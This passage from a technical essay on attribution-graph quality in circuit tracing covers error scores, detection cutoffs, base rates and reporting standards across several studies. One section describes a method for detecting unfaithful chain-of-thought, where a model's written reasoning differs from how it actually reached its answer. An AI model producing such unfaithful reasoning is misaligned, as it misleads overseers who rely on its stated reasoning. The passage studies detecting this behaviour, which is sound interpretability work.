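| Reconstruction error per token | Moderate: rises on new kinds of text, mostly in SAEs | One model run | Some tokens have large errors on any text |
| Number of active features | Moderate: rises with typos and new kinds of text in SAEs | One model run | Activation function and prompt length |
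| Rarity of active features | Moderate: the energy score detects typos well, but only in SAEs | One model run, plus firing rates from ordinary text | Text may be unfamiliar to the model instead |
| Pattern of active features | Strong for very different images, weak for similar ones; little evidence from language models | One model run, plus averages from similar prompts | Finetuning, and variation among familiar inputs |
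| Replacement-model agreement | Weak: averages from SAEs, no test on single prompts | Two model runs | The original model's confidence |

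## What thresholds do researchers apply before trusting a graph?

Without a detection test, nobody knows how low a graph's score has to be before the prompt is probably unfamiliar. Papers that use circuit tracing still contain plenty of numbers that look like quality standards, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

- **Exclusion cutoff:** a score below which the researcher discards a prompt or its graph.
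- **Reported score:** a number that describes a graph, with no consequence attached.
- **Dictionary check:** an average over many texts, such as the share of variance that a transcoder leaves unexplained.
- **Pruning setting:** a limit on how much of the graph the program keeps for display.

Exclusion cutoffs based on graph quality seem to be missing from published practice. Researchers do exclude prompts, but usually because of the model's answer.

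### The original papers give no cutoff

Ameisen and colleagues write that their graph scores helped to "flag prompts our method performs poorly on", but they don't say how low a score has to be. They also say they don't treat the scores as fundamental quantities to optimise.

Lindsey and colleagues give no cutoff either in their companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. This figure is a judgement about usefulness, not a measure of how many prompts were familiar to the CLT. A graph can give little insight because the model computed the answer through attention, or because the mechanism is too complicated to summarise. A graph can also be useful despite its errors, as Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in graphs that contained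 error nodes.

The published case studies all come from the quarter of prompts where tracing succeeded, so their scores alone can't show what separates good graphs from bad ones. A group that has already traced hundreds of prompts could find out with little extra work by labelling each graph as useful or not before looking at its score, then checking whether the scores predict the labels.

Per-prompt scores could also help to explain some ambiguous results. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned ahead or the CLT had no features for the planned words. In their main example, the planning features appeared on the line break before the new line, so an unusually high reconstruction error at that token in the other poems would suggest that the CLT lacked the features.

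Lindsey and colleagues relied on intervention instead. After labelling and grouping the features, they changed them in the original model, and they regard the effects on the model's output as the most important validation.

### Pruning settings are about legibility

Ameisen and colleagues first keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence, typically about 1 in 500 of the original edges. They call both thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve the important paths in a graph small enough to read.

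A setting of 80% refers to the combined influence of features, tokens and error nodes, not to how much of the answer the graph explains. The program can therefore reach 80% on any prompt, however badly the transcoder fits.

The earlier worked example, with one token and two features, shows how misleading the result can be. Each feature has an influence of 0.6 on the output, the token has 0.54, and the three error nodes have 0.46 combined, for a total of 2.2. The published pseudocode keeps only the two features and the token, because they have 79% of the total and the next node would take it past 80%. The pruned graph contains no error nodes, although they supply 46% of the influence on the output.

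For the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues also tagged some nodes of interest by hand to keep them through an extra round of pruning, and merged the error nodes at each token into one. This is sensible for a figure, but any score computed on such a graph would depend partly on which nodes the researchers found interesting.

The documentation for *circuit-tracer* gives default limits on graph size, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, computes replacement and completeness scores. Neither seems to recommend a minimum score.

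### How recent studies choose their prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, score a graph and then test it causally. Their program sorts the graph's features into labelled groups, such as "Texas" or "say Austin", by how each feature responds to a few related prompts. With a public CLT for Gemma-2-2B and a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the grouped features had a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A grouping made by hand for the same prompt scored 0.70 and 0.30. As with pruning, features left out count as error, so these numbers aren't comparable with scores for full graphs.

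Birardi and Paulo did not drop any prompts for low scores. They also kept prompts on which the right answer wasn't the model's first choice, which often happened with states such as Nevada and Maine. Their cutoffs apply to features, and the program leaves a feature ungrouped if its role or name is consistent on fewer than 60% of the test prompts.

Birardi and Paulo then tried to change the model's answer by suppressing one entity's groups and amplifying another's. This worked for 72.8% of pairs of US states and 77.8% of pairs of book characters, but only 41.7% of pairs of company products and 18.9% of pairs of paintings. They say it is unclear whether the failures come from the grouping, the graphs or the CLT. Full-graph scores for each domain would help narrow down the cause. If the painting prompts scored far below the state prompts, the CLT would be the first cause to suspect.

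In their study of planning in Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen used two rules to decide which examples to trace. On short grammatical tasks, such as choosing "an" because the next word will be "accountant", they traced every example, including those the model got wrong. For rhyming couplets, they traced only those where the model had produced a rhyme, up to 100 per model. The main text contains no replacement or completeness scores.

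Such scores would help explain why far fewer planning features were active when the 4B and 8B models wrongly chose "a" over "an" than when they chose correctly. The models may simply have planned less, but if the transcoders fitted those prompts badly, some of the planning could be hidden in the error nodes. Comparing the error shares for right and wrong answers would test this second explanation.

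In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3-4B on a mixture of text and images. They checked the dictionary as a whole and found that these transcoders left less variance unexplained in every layer than transcoders trained on text alone. They point out that this measure is computed on the same kind of data as the training set, so it doesn't directly show how well the transcoders explain other inputs. It also isn't a clean comparison of the two dictionaries, because images may be easier to reconstruct than text.

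In one case study by Yang and colleagues, the model mistakes a picture of a six-fingered hand for an ordinary hand. They attribute the mistake to strong "hand" features that activate "five", while features for "6" stay weak. But transcoders might represent such an unusual image poorly. If error nodes carry part of the information about the sixth finger, the "6" features would look weaker than the model's own representation of that information. Comparing the error share for this graph with those for graphs of ordinary hands would show how seriously to take this possibility. The interventions don't resolve the question because Yang and colleagues ran them on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs.

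A graph's quality matters in a different way when a program uses it as evidence without anyone looking at it. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect when the reasoning that a model writes out differs from how it actually reached its answer. For each sentence of the reasoning, the method works as follows:

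1. Discard tokens that the model found very predictable.
2. Rank the rest, mainly by how much replacing each one changes the rest of the sentence and the model's next predictions, and keep the top few.
3. Trace a graph back from the last of these tokens, using only features at the selected positions.
4. Compress the graph into a vector.

The program links the vectors for all the sentences into one structure, builds a second structure from the model's internal activations on the written sentences, and measures the distance between the two. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

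Shen and colleagues use thresholds to select tokens, and they don't check the quality of the graph. They list tokens, features and outputs as the graph's nodes, but not error nodes. If the transcoders reconstruct a sentence badly, its graph would therefore have parts missing, which could increase the distance even if the written reasoning was faithful. One way to test this would be to check whether distance rises with error share among reasoning that people have labelled as faithful.

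| Study | Prompts traced | Graph scores | Dictionary check | Pruning (nodes / edges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Random passages and handwritten prompts | Averages and a few examples | Reconstruction error, feature density and output agreement | 80% / 98% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Case studies chosen for insight | No cutoff | In the companion paper | 80% / 98%, plus hand-tagged nodes |
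| Birardi and Paulo | Right and wrong answers | 0.83 and 0.53 for one grouped graph | None in the main text | 80% / 85% |
| Hanna and Ameisen | All examples for short tasks, only successful rhymes for couplets | None in the main text | None in the main text | 80% / 98% |
| Yang and colleagues | Case studies, including a wrong answer | None in the main text | Unexplained variance by layer | 80% / 98% |
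| Shen and colleagues | Sentences of written reasoning | Not part of the method | Not part of the method | Only features at selected tokens |

The agent-memory study and Zhuo and colleagues also selected prompts by whether the model answered correctly. This filter suits studies of how a model succeeds, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the dictionary fits the prompt. The scrambled malware request would have passed because the model rightly refused it, yet error nodes filled the part of the graph that mattered.

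### Setting a cutoff from reference prompts

A researcher who has scored a set of reference prompts can turn the comparison with a new prompt into a number. If k out of n references score as low as the new prompt or lower, then

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 260 reference prompts, the number that Ameisen and colleagues used to evaluate their graphs, a new prompt that scores below all but 4 of them has p = 5/261, or about 0.019. If the new prompt is the same kind of text as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 261 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the lowest five is 5/261. Unlike a cutoff in standard deviations, this method doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve.

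With n reference prompts, p can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which limits how strict the cutoff can be. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 references, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. The cutoff also depends on which references the researcher drew. For a cutoff at the fifth-lowest of 260 scores, the true false-alarm rate would average 1.9%, but it could easily be from 0.6% to 3.9%.

Checking several measures raises the rate of false alarms. If six independent measures each flag 2% of familiar prompts, at least one will flag about 11%. To keep the total at 2%, each measure could flag only about 0.33%, which requires 299 reference prompts. The problem is much worse for a grid of hundreds of errors, so it is better to rank prompts by a single number from the grid, such as the largest error relative to its layer.

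Choosing the references is harder than computing p. Random passages from the dictionary's training distribution are the natural choice for detecting distribution shift, but a short factual prompt may score differently from them just because of its form. Prompts with the same form control for this, but they may share whatever makes the new prompt unfamiliar. For example, Yang and colleagues collected 20 to 100 related images for each image they traced, to help them interpret features. Comparing a sea otter picture's score with the scores for such a set would show whether it is unusual among sea otter pictures, but not whether the transcoders reconstruct all sea otter pictures badly.

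It is therefore best to compare a prompt's score with those of both random passages and prompts of the same form. If the score is low compared with random passages but normal for prompts of that form, the dictionary handles that type of prompt badly or the type needs more steps. A score that is low compared with both sets suggests that the cause is specific to that prompt.

The time required depends on the model. Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or two per graph for Qwen-3 14B, so 260 references would take roughly four to nine hours. Yang and colleagues report 20 minutes for a simple question about an image, and at that rate 260 references would take more than three and a half days. The researcher can reuse the scores for every later prompt of similar length.

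### Most flagged prompts may be familiar

The chance that a prompt is unfamiliar depends on how common unfamiliar prompts are as well as on its p-value, so a p-value of 0.019 doesn't mean that the chance is 98%.

In the typo experiment by Suresh and colleagues, a cutoff two standard deviations above the mean accepted 97.7% of clean samples and caught 99.8% of heavily misspelled ones. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, not a transcoder. Suppose an equally accurate detector for transcoders checked 10,000 prompts, 100 of them unfamiliar. It would flag nearly all of the unfamiliar prompts, but also about 228 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about 30% of the flagged prompts would be unfamiliar.

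In general, if a share u of prompts is unfamiliar, and the cutoff catches a share d of those while wrongly flagging a share f of the familiar ones, then

share of flagged prompts that are unfamiliar = ud / (ud + (1 − u)f)

The table applies this to the typo detector at two and three standard deviations, and to the image detector by Oh and colleagues on categories close to familiar ones. The image detector missed 82.4% of unfamiliar images in that test, at a cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar images.

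| Unfamiliar prompts | Heavy typos, 2σ cutoff | Heavy typos, 3σ cutoff | Similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 82% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 98% | 28% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | Over 99% | 78% |

When unfamiliar prompts are rare, a stricter cutoff can make flags far more reliable. The 3σ cutoff misses about 11% of the misspelled samples but wrongly flags only 0.2% of the clean ones. Ranking a prompt against reference prompts would require at least 499 of them to match that false alarm rate.

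For subtle shifts, a detector's result may be of little use, whether it flags an input or passes it. If 1 input in 10 is unfamiliar, nearly 9% of the inputs that pass the image detector would still be unfamiliar, barely below the 10% before testing.

The base rate to assume for unfamiliar prompts depends on the project. They might be nearly all of the prompts in a study of jailbreaks, but very few when someone is tracing simple facts in plain English. When they are that rare, a flag isn't a good reason to discard a prompt, but it is a good reason to rewrite it in ordinary wording and trace it again.

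### Is a fixed cutoff a good idea?

A researcher who commits in advance to a fixed cutoff, such as a replacement score of 0.5, can't keep a bad graph just because its explanation is appealing. Automated pipelines also need some rule, because nobody inspects each graph. A purely relative cutoff will pass almost everything if the dictionary is poor. The PLT graph that Ameisen and colleagues give as an example has a replacement score of 0.37. If that score were typical for those PLTs, a relative cutoff would pass the graph even though 63% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

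That example is also a good reason not to set a universal threshold. The prompt appears to be "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Its CLT graph scores 0.61, so a cutoff of 0.5 would accept the prompt with the CLT and reject it with the PLT. The PLT graph might even be more faithful, since CLTs can skip steps that the model takes.

A graph with a low replacement score can still be useful. Birardi and Paulo compared their automatically generated feature groups with handmade ones by trying to change the model's answer from 49 other state capitals to Austin. Their groups for the Dallas prompt succeeded for 40 states and the handmade groups for 38, while randomly chosen features never succeeded. The handmade graph's replacement score was only 0.30, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have excluded features that worked. The test is limited, because the groups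 for the other 49 states came from the automatic method in both cases, and changing an answer doesn't require a complete explanation.

Cutoffs can also bias a study's conclusions. Questions that take more steps tend to have lower replacement scores, so discarding low-scoring graphs would leave a sample that understates how many steps the model's reasoning takes. Cutoffs also give researchers an incentive to raise scores by allowing more active features, which makes the graphs harder to read without necessarily making them more accurate.

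It seems most sensible to set cutoffs separately for each dictionary and to treat a low score as a reason to investigate. Many researchers use the same few public dictionaries, such as the Qwen-3 transcoders. If a dictionary's publishers also released scores for several hundred ordinary prompts, users could compute p without tracing those prompts again. They could add a fixed minimum score for that dictionary once someone has shown that graphs below it usually fail intervention tests.

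### What to report for each traced prompt

Most of the information that readers need is cheap to collect, because the program has already computed it or the researcher already knows it:

- **The prompt and output:** the exact text, the token traced, its probability and whether it was correct.
- **The dictionary:** its name and version, what text it was trained on, and whether it was made for this version of the model.
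- **Full-graph scores:** replacement and completeness before pruning, with p and a description of the reference prompts.
- **The location of the error:** the tokens and layers that contribute most to the error share.
- **Graph size:** the pruning settings, and whether the graph reached the limit on feature nodes.
- **Interventions:** which features the researcher changed, by how much and at which layers, including attempts that had no effect.

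The paper should also state how many prompts the researchers traced and why they left any out. Three clear graphs from three prompts mean something different than three from fifty. If the researchers excluded prompts because of a score, they should report the main result with and without those prompts.

An entry for one prompt could be as short as this invented example: "The full graph scored 0.44 on replacement and 0.78 on completeness. Of 260 web passages of similar length, 17 scored as low on replacement (p = 0.07). Error was highest at 'escrow', layers 8–12. Suppressing the 'property law' features at −1 changed the answer, but suppressing the 'contract' features did not." A reader could see from this that the replacement score is low but not extraordinary, and that claims about how the model processed "escrow" need more support than claims about the rest of the graph.
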